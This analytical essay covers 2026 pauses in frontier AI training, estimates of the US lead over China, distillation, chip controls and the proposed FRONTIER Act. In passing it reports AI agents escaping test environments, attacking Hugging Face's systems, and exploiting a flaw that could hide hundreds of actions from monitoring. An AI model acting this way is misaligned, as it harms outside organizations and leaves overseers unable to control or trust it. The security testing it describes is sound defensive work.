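For a disclosure law, China's response hardly matters, but for a pause of several months it could decide whether the lead survives.

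## The 2026 development pauses and the American lead over China

No American law seems to have delayed a frontier model by months. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to briefly pause some of their work after their models escaped test environments or broke into other organizations' systems.

### What stopped, and for how long

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, such as hard maths problems, and rewarding success. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now use more than half their computing power for RL and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A developer that pauses RL on its best models therefore halts much of the work that improves them.

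| Company | When | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From July, after the attack on Hugging Face | Research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or reach the internet | Varied; some runs were still on hold in mid-August |
| OpenAI | Announced 18 August | RL on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | On hold when OpenAI announced the two-week pause | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
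| Anthropic | Announced 31 August | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier RL environments | Several weeks for the RL environments |
| OpenAI | From 20 September | RL and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |

OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and its later post *Path to Astra* gave the date its largest run restarted. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Anthropic announced its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

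OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days.

The two-week pause and the 11-day pause add up to 25 days, about 12% of a seven-month lead. That overstates the loss, because OpenAI continued other work and its American competitors didn't pause. But the pauses also had drawbacks that lasted after training resumed. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring its models now takes extra computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored models use when they run.

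The September pause delayed OpenAI's training but improved its security. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Most estimates of the lead fall between three and nine months. Researchers usually measure it by finding when American models first matched the test results of the best Chinese models. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of about seven months, according to ChinaTalk's December 2026 analysis of how an American slowdown would affect Chinese AI. The American standards agency NIST tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind, Inc. Russia reports. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of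 four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

Epoch dates each model from its public release, which probably understates the American lead. American developers often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese company Zhipu, warns in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap may be widening because American companies have many unreleased models.

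These estimates also measure past gaps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 defines the gap as the time one country takes to match another's capabilities. If a Chinese model released in December matches an American one from May, China was seven months behind at that level of capability. It may take five months or ten to match the best American model of December.

Other analysts compare scores and find a much smaller gap. In its 2026 AI Index, Stanford University said the gap had "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3%, down from 9% in May. It used the LiveBench test, on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek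 narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

Estimates of the American lead in months are more useful than gaps in test scores for judging a delay, because a delay is also a length of time. A 2.3-point gap on LiveBench is nearly five months of progress if the best American score rises by half a point a month, but about five weeks if it rises by two points a month. The percentage gap also depends heavily on the test. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, the best public American model scored 65 in late November and the best Chinese one 47, a gap of 28%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

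### Did the lead move?

There is no clear sign that the pauses shortened the lead. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July. By mid-September, after OpenAI's two-week pause, it had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Epoch put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and thinks the gap could reach nine months.

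Bloomberg Intelligence, by contrast, found that the American lead narrowed between May and October. But the lead had already narrowed from 15% to 9% before the pauses began, and the British institute also found China catching up by July. The pauses can't have caused either of those changes.

David Sacks's own estimates don't show a shrinking lead either. In 2025 he thought America was "maybe three to six months ahead", as quoted in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. In June 2026 he put the lead at six to nine months.

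The pauses were a weak test of whether pausing shrinks the American lead, because they were short and staggered. The lead depends on the best American model, and OpenAI's competitors could still release better models while it stopped some of its training. The US government also tightened its chip rules in the autumn, and American developers made their models harder to copy. Both changes would tend to lengthen the lead, so they could hide a small loss from the pauses. The record is good evidence that one company can stop for a few weeks without handing China the lead, but poor evidence of what would happen if every American company stopped for many months.

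### Why so much computing power buys so small a lead

The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress estimates from past progress that this advantage alone should put America about 13 months ahead. The observed lead is smaller, and the institute attributes most of the difference to distillation, which it thinks narrows the lead by about 6.5 months. Both estimates come from ChinaTalk's account of the institute's study.

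Distillation is valuable because it lets a developer skip expensive experiments. An American model may need thousands of attempts to learn how to solve a type of problem through reinforcement learning. A Chinese developer can then pay for access to the finished model, have it solve similar problems, and train its own model on the answers. According to Hindustan Times, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a maths test from 14.6% to 45.8%. The method works the same way when the examples come from another company's model.

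Anthropic's counts suggest that copying has grown quickly. Of the 16 million exchanges it disclosed in February, about 13 million came from the Chinese company MiniMax and focused on programming by AI agents. In September it reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for more than 151 million exchanges. But these counts don't measure how much the Chinese models improved.

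Chinese developers also benefit in other ways from being behind. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. A developer that waits a few months can often buy the same specialized data and training tasks for far less than American companies paid. It also learns which methods work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months, despite limited public information.

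The 6.5-month estimate is uncertain. It relies partly on DeepSeek's own experiments, because there is little other evidence, and the numbers fit together only roughly. If the true lag is nine months, as ChinaTalk's adjustment for unreleased models suggests, adding 6.5 gives a lag of 15.5 months without distillation, more than the 13 months estimated from computing power. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, whom Hindustan Times cites, starts from a smaller lag of three to six months and thinks it could almost double without distillation.

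Some people who follow the technical work think these estimates overstate the effect of copying. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that training on the outputs of frontier models is an efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but denies that it is the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* adds that most distillation is fairly ordinary work, such as cleaning up existing data, which a developer could do with many models. It describes the likely effect of the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February as "very mixed".

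AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to one report, he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Another paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would hardly ever put ByteDance ahead. If that is right, distillation helps China stay close behind the United States but does little to help it overtake.

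### Turning money into time

The Institute for Progress's figures can be used to estimate roughly how many months a developer loses if a rule reduces its computing power. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. This assumes that progress follows the logarithm of computing power, so that going from one unit to two helps as much as going from eight to 16. A developer that loses a fraction f of its computing power then falls behind by 3.25 × log₂(1/(1 − f)) months.

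| What happens to American developers | Lead lost |
|---|---|
| They lose 1% of their computing power | 1.4 days |
| They lose 10% | 15 days |
| They lose half | 3.25 months |
| They halt development for a month | Up to a month |

The losses in the first three rows happen once, not every year. A developer with 1% less computing power would stay 1.4 days behind where it would otherwise have been.

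Scott Alexander estimates that a light rule would add 1% to the cost of training, which would therefore shorten a seven-month lead by less than 1%. This probably overstates the effect on progress, since a rich company can pay for tests without buying fewer chips. But a complete halt of 11 days could shorten the lead as much as permanently losing 7% of a developer's computing power. Someone worried about China should therefore care much more about whether a rule makes developers wait than about how much money it costs them.

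OpenAI's monitoring shows that a safety measure can also slow development enough to matter. If the 20% overhead applied to all of the company's computing, it would delay progress by about 26 days. It applies only to some of that work, so the real delay is shorter. If half of OpenAI's computing power went to monitored work, for example, the delay would be about 14 days. A rule that forced such monitoring on every developer would be much more burdensome than a rule to publish a safety plan, although it would add little burden for a company that already does the monitoring voluntarily.

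The conversion is limited because it applies a relationship between two countries' industries to small changes within one of them. It also counts only computing power, while a rule could instead take up the time of a few researchers whom the company can't replace. And if AI systems begin to do most AI research, losing chips would also mean losing researchers, so each percentage point of computing power lost could slow progress more than it does now.

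Each month of a halt sets development back by up to a month, and not always a full month, because staff keep working. They can analyze old results, prepare the next run and, as at OpenAI, continue smaller experiments, so some of the delayed work goes faster when the halt ends. Developments in China during the halt affect the American lead at least as much.

### Would China keep going?

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people planning a slowdown should ask how large the gap would be after America slowed down. The answer depends on how much of China's progress is home-grown and how much comes from America through distillation, smuggled chips, bought training tasks and spying.

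Suppose America is seven months ahead of China and all American developers stop training for three months. If Chinese progress doesn't depend at all on American work, the lead falls to four months and stays there.

Suppose that Chinese developers make progress only by copying models that America released seven months earlier. The lead still falls to four months at first, because they have a backlog of American models to learn from. The backlog runs out four months after American training resumes. Chinese progress then stalls for three months, and the lead returns to seven.

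The two cases differ even more if the halt lasts eight months. A home-grown rival would end up a month ahead, while a pure copier would only have drawn level, with nothing left to copy. Qian quotes Dario Amodei's warning that China will pull ahead if America slows by more than its lead. That warning fits a home-grown rival much better than a copier, and China is somewhere between the two. If the Institute for Progress is about right, copying explains much of how close China is, but Chinese developers would still make progress without it.

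A long halt would also give China time to reorganize. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that what matters is how much computing power goes into a single project. It puts Google's share of the world's advanced computing power at about 15% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. If Beijing pooled its companies' chips and tripled the computing power of its largest project, it would gain about five months under the logarithmic rule. But pooling would require rival companies to give up chips they need for their customers, and Beijing could do it whether or not America paused.

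China's other strengths would probably help it less. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian notes that industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace advanced chips. Chinese researchers aren't returning home in large numbers either. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

### Holding back releases

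A government that wanted more safety testing could let developers keep training models but make them wait longer before releasing them. According to ChinaTalk, delaying releases would probably preserve the American lead and might extend it, whereas limiting training would erase a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it.

Chinese developers can't distil a model until they can use it. If every American developer held each new model back from release for an extra six months, a rival that only copies would fall from seven months behind to 13, because it would be learning from models six months older. A rival that develops its own models would stay seven months behind. The delay itself wouldn't shorten the American lead in what developers can build in either case.

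The delay would shorten the American lead in models that customers can buy. The best American model on the market would be only one month ahead of the best home-grown Chinese one. American hospitals, programmers and small businesses would have to use older models or buy Chinese ones. American developers would also lose revenue that pays for chips and researchers. ChinaTalk accepts that they would lose revenue but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese companies. The harm from the delay would depend partly on whether the government and selected companies got early access.

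A release delay also does not slow the development of more dangerous models, as ChinaTalk acknowledges. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so keeping a model inside the company does not guarantee safety. If developers had to hold models back, they would have even more powerful unreleased systems, which would make internal security more important. A delay is more useful against misuse by customers than against a model that escapes its developer.

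American companies are already trying to stop distillation without delaying releases. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though they may cost it about 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attackers in an internal test recovered a model's hidden reasoning 54.0% of the time with the old safeguards and 0.2% with the new ones.

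The companies reported these results themselves. Hiding a model's reasoning also has limits. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. A programming agent's actions also remain visible when it edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to copy. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

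Blocking distillation, if it worked, might extend America's lead towards 13 months, which would allow a longer pause. But the progress China still made would be home-grown, so an American pause would do less to slow it, and each month of pausing would shrink the lead by closer to a full month. A country that wanted to pause for a long time would still be better off starting 13 months ahead than seven.

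### Chips matter more than paperwork

By the same conversion, chip exports could shorten America's lead by months. In the Institute for Progress's projections for 2026, smuggling cuts America's advantage in new computing power from 31-fold to 10-fold, and direct chip sales would cut it to about twofold. If those ratios lasted long enough to become the ratio of total computing power, smuggling would shorten the lead by about 5.3 months and direct sales by another 7.5. A 1% compliance cost, by comparison, would shorten it by 1.4 days.

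The United States approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips, to China in January 2026, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it in order to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. An approval doesn't show how many chips reached China. Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year, made for games and design, that fall just under the export limits.

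Smuggling is smaller but still substantial. Trade data suggest that about $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. One smuggling network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. But enforcement can work. Malaysia began to require export permits after Washington threatened to restrict shipments there, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

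80,000 Hours identifies renting as the largest channel through which Chinese companies get access to advanced American chips. Until the autumn, American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips in foreign data centers. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

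Washington has begun to close this gap. Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting to Chinese companies, that data centers elsewhere in Asia now have spare capacity, and that Zhipu reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to chips. Washington also said on 16 November that it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

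Chip controls also have drawbacks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that America should keep Chinese developers dependent on its technology by selling them chips. Nvidia would profit from those sales, but his argument has some force, since DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips. The switch will be difficult. According to Tom's Hardware's figures, Nvidia's Rubin chip can do 25 times as many low-precision calculations per second as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. Even if the controls made China self-sufficient in chips in ten years, they could still protect the American lead for most of that time.

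### Can safety rules lengthen the lead?

If China stole the weights of America's best unreleased model, it could erase the American lead in a day. America could pull ahead again, since China would not necessarily know how to build the next model, but China would still have the stolen one. A rule that improved security could therefore protect more of the lead than it lost by slowing American developers.

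Suppose that theft would erase America's seven-month lead and has a 5% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is about 11 days of lead a year. A rule that lowered the chance to 3% would save about four days a year, three times the one-time loss from using 1% of computing power for compliance. These probabilities are invented, but they show that even a modest improvement in security could save more of the lead than compliance with a light rule would lose.

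The kind of measures OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face attack could help. It isolated risky work from the internet, reduced the number of permanent access privileges and removed vulnerable shared services. These changes would make it harder for an intruder or an escaped agent to get from one machine to the others. Outside checks could find further weaknesses. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its main safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

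SB 53 and the RAISE Act would produce only some of this benefit, because they set no minimum level of security. A binding security standard would protect the American lead better but would be more likely to delay work, as OpenAI found when it moved its research into safer environments.

Rules on chips could also serve both purposes. If exported chips had to report their location, a smuggler couldn't hide them by changing the label. Location tracking would not stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay in a Malaysian data center, so a rule against that would have to make the data center identify its customers. SB 1047's customer checks at large computing clusters were meant to prevent catastrophe, and similar checks would also make it easier to enforce limits on renting to Chinese companies.

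### What is a month of lead worth?

A lead is useful for safety only if developers give up some of it by slowing down. Amodei wants to keep the lead as large as possible to give American companies "breathing room" to do this, but that doesn't determine how much of the lead they should give up.

One way to judge a halt or a rule is to compare the risk of being overtaken with the risk of catastrophe. Suppose each month of lead that America loses raises the chance that China overtakes it by two percentage points, and suppose that being overtaken would be as bad as an AI catastrophe. A three-month halt would then have to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than six points to be worthwhile. An 11-day halt would have to lower it by about 0.7 points, and a light rule that shortened the lead by 1.4 days would have to lower it by about 0.1 points.

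The two points are an assumption, and the first month of a seven-month lead is probably worth less than the last. Someone would want a larger reduction in risk if they thought a Chinese lead would be far worse than an AI accident, and would accept a smaller one if they expected China to slow down too.

How much a pause reduces the risk depends on what developers do with it. OpenAI used its 11 days to find and close escape routes, which seems a good use of a small part of the lead. It might have found fewer in a second 11 days. A pause of the same length without specific tests to run or flaws to fix would use up just as much of the lead and reduce the risk very little.

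## The FRONTIER Act: one federal rule, and whether light rules grow heavier

No American law required the pauses of 2026, but the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let the federal government order one. It would also replace much of the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois with a single national rule, which many technology companies say they want. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925.

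People often confuse the FRONTIER Act with the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. The draft also covered schools, jobs and cybersecurity. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan split most of it into 11 bills and put the safety rules for the largest models in the FRONTIER Act. The table shows how those rules changed by comparing the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with the draft, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) and Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

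| | June draft | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside checks | A licensed auditor every six months | A yearly audit; the very largest companies also need a licensed verifier |
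| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| State laws it overrides | Those on how companies develop AI models, for three years | Those on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk, with no end date |

Some people still confuse H.R. 9925 with the June draft. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Utah legislator at a conference on 1 December criticized the federal proposal for a three-year freeze on state laws. That freeze was in the June draft. H.R. 9925 overrides fewer state laws, but it does so permanently.

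### Coverage and incident reports

H.R. 9925 has the same computing threshold as SB 53, but its duties increase with a company's size. A "large" developer meets the thresholds in the table, and a "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years.

Counting spending makes sense because a company can train a dangerous model before it has many customers. A company with $100 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in yearly AI spending would escape SB 53's main duties, but not the federal ones. The $1 billion requirement still excludes nearly every startup. The computing threshold would probably exclude Chinese developers too, because even their largest models have used only about a fifth of that amount.

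All frontier developers would have to publish a report when they release a model. Large ones would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, register every year and pay a fee. These rules are close to the RAISE Act's, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also set minimum requirements for the frameworks. SB 53 has no such requirements. As an example of what can happen without them, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, cites Elon Musk's company xAI, which complies with SB 53 by describing its safety practices only in cursory, general terms.

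The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation for each day it continues, so a month-long failure could cost $30 million. The June draft had the same daily formula, which IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* contrasts with the state laws' caps of $1 million to $3 million.

The bill also defines a reportable incident more broadly than California's SB 53 does. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, while H.R. 9925 counts any loss of control and any unauthorized access to a model's weights. Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face, along with many of the 80 or so losses of control that California alleges. If each report took 20 hours at $200 an hour, 80 reports would cost $320,000, which is little to spend for an early warning.

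But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so a company whose agent left its test environment for a minute and then stopped could argue that the agent was never out of control.

### Auditors and verifiers

Large developers would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own frameworks. The auditor would see unredacted records, and the developer would publish a summary and a redacted report. This addresses the main weakness of SB 53, which leaves journalists and employees to discover broken promises.

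Very large developers would also hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. It would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough, and report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether the plan was adequate.

The cost is hard to predict because nobody has run this system. Suppose a verifier spent $5 million a year on one company, which Scott Alexander estimates is METR's entire yearly budget. That would be 0.3% of revenue for a company just over the "very large" threshold, which works out to about $1.7 billion a year. Neither check has to finish before a release, so the main risk of delay is that a company holds a model back after a critical report, which is sometimes the right decision.

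The bill directs verifiers to accept a company's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a surprisingly weak standard. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $10 billion, so it would pass even if a cheap safeguard would remove most of the danger.

It is also unclear what happens if a company fails an audit. Bullock criticized the June draft because a developer could hire an auditor, open its records and then ignore the advice. H.R. 9925 requires a written response, but later regulations would determine when a company must fix a problem.

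Under the Illinois law, SB 315, the company chooses and pays its auditor, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thinks the state lacks the capacity to prevent this, and the law doesn't explicitly let an agency write more detailed rules. The federal bill would also let companies choose and pay their verifiers, but the Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's license if the models it approved turned out to be unsafe.

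The same bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless they committed willful misconduct. Bullock thinks fear of lawsuits is the only thing that might discourage companies from hiring lenient auditors in Illinois. Congress would therefore rely heavily on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke licenses.

### The power to stop a model

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment, that lasts up to 45 days. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decided the danger was too urgent. A final order would require written findings and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings.

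The company could request a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within another 30. But it couldn't go to court until the Secretary issued a final order, except to bring constitutional claims. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could face 10 years in prison.

The power is broader than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of very large harm. If these definitions are read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be years away. A court might read them more narrowly.

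The competitiveness objection applies best to this part of the bill, because an order would stop work. A provisional order alone could last 45 days, compared with 25 for OpenAI's two main pauses combined. A final order could extend that to 135 days, more than 60% of a seven-month lead if the orders stopped every leading developer. But an order would apply to particular models at one company, so its American competitors could continue. The average delay would also be much shorter than the maximum. If a company had a 2% chance each year of a 90-day order, it would lose an average of 1.8 days a year.

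The government can stop models without this bill. In June, its export-control directive led Anthropic to block access to two models. Bullock calls this a "de facto licensing regime". He objects that officials improvised it from powers never meant for AI, and that Anthropic got no due process.

H.R. 9925 would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company would then at least get written reasons, a time limit and a hearing. The emergency power could therefore reduce the overall burden on a company that expects more directives like the one in June. But officials could still act without these protections by giving another reason, such as keeping technology away from foreign spies.

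### Which state laws would survive?

H.R. 9925 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and disclosure about catastrophic risk. The bill would also affect existing laws, despite the word "new", because it bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets.

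States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce laws that don't single out AI developers. California's suit against OpenAI relies on laws of that kind, so it could probably continue. SB 53's whistleblower protections also seem to fall outside the three areas where the bill would override state law. That matters because the federal bill has none, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes.

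The timing is a worse problem. The bill sets no later date for overriding state laws, so it would override them as soon as it was enacted, while companies would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. During that year, developers might have no legal duty to publish a framework. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements are ready.

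On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a different approach, called floor preemption, in which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

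A federal floor, which states could exceed, would protect the public better if the federal rule proved too weak, but it would give companies less of the uniformity they want. It could also be hard to apply, because a state law can be weaker on one duty and stronger on another. California allows 15 days to report incidents, compared with the federal 72 hours, but its whistleblower protections are stronger than anything in H.R. 9925. Comparing the laws one duty at a time would give a clearer answer than asking which is more protective overall.

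### How much do the state laws really conflict?

Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues that differing state rules make it complicated for companies to operate nationwide. His example, which Keith reports, is online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. These requirements do conflict, because obeying one makes it harder to obey the other.

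The frontier-model laws don't conflict in that way. Bullock describes the disclosure provisions in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. Most of the remaining differences mean that one state asks for something extra:

| Duty | How the states differ | What a company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework and release report | Hardly at all | Write them once |
| Incident report | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Meet the shortest deadline everywhere |
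| Outside audit | Only Illinois requires one, yearly from 2028 | Hire one auditor |
| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois have it, New York doesn't | Adopt one policy for all staff |
| Registration and fee | New York requires them, California doesn't | Register and pay in New York |

The audit is the only item in the table that adds much work. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) identifies it as the closest state parallel to the federal draft's verifiers. Lawmakers have also found it the hardest duty to agree on. According to CSIS, California's legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but dropped it before the final text, and New York's removed it after fierce opposition. A Michigan bill that includes it isn't close to passing.

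The overlap could get worse. If ten states each required a different kind of audit, a company couldn't satisfy them all by hiring one auditor. A national rule would be a sensible precaution against that, but for now the complaint applies more to possible future laws than to the current ones on frontier models.

### Where the $600 billion comes from

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this (94%) is extra tax revenue from the economic growth he predicts as businesses adopt AI faster.

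The federal government collects roughly 17% of GDP in taxes, so $561 billion in revenue would require about $3.3 trillion in additional output. Spread over ten years, that is about 1% of today's GDP every year, and state AI laws would have to be holding back the whole economy by that much. Even the GDPR raised production costs by well under 1% in the industries that Demirer and colleagues studied, though that estimate leaves out any effect on innovation.

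The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. If the true effect on growth were a tenth as large, the extra revenue would fall to $56 billion.

Even if all of CCIA's assumptions are right, the figure has little to do with H.R. 9925. Whether a hospital or a bank adopts AI depends mainly on rules about using it, and the bill leaves those rules to the states. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but only three states have frontier-model laws like SB 53.

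Even a rough upper estimate of the savings on paperwork is much smaller. Suppose complying with each state's law cost a developer $562,000 a year, the highest of the chatbots' estimates for New York, and no work carried over from one state to another. Replacing three laws with one equally demanding law would save five companies a total of $5.6 million a year. Over nine years they would save about $50 million, less than 0.01% of $600 billion. H.R. 9925 is more demanding than the state laws, so it might increase compliance costs instead.

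### Orders, reviews and promises

Supporters of preemption have tried several times to achieve it without a federal safety law. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to put one in the annual defense bill also failed.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depends on judges and on how much the states want the money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that some state AI laws are already invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center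 replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

The White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", although it had just helped to defeat a light rule in Utah. The Utah bill had the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53 and placed its heaviest duties on companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. It would have required them to publish safety plans and to report incidents within 15 days. In February the White House told the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration may have objected more to a state making the rule than to the rule itself.

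The White House's position shifted after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. CSIS reports that the administration considered requiring review before release but settled in June for a voluntary program. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, also agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test theirs.

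Voluntary review is flexible, and it lets officials learn about a model before the public gets it. But a company can refuse, and the public may never learn what the testers found. A company that has just watched the government cut off a competitor's model may feel it can't safely refuse. It would then have some of the burden of a compulsory review without the procedural rights a statute could provide.

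In late September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is also voluntary, and Anthropic showed in February how easily a company can drop a voluntary promise when competition makes it hard to keep.

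### The bill after the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. H.R. 9925 expires with the old Congress in early January unless it passes first, so Trahan will probably have to introduce a new version.

The new majority makes a stricter bill more likely to pass the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Trump could also veto the bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, which means at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Losing Obernolte's support would therefore hurt the bill's chances, and floor preemption may drive him away. None of the three speakers at the December conference predicted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year.

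### Do light rules grow into heavy ones?

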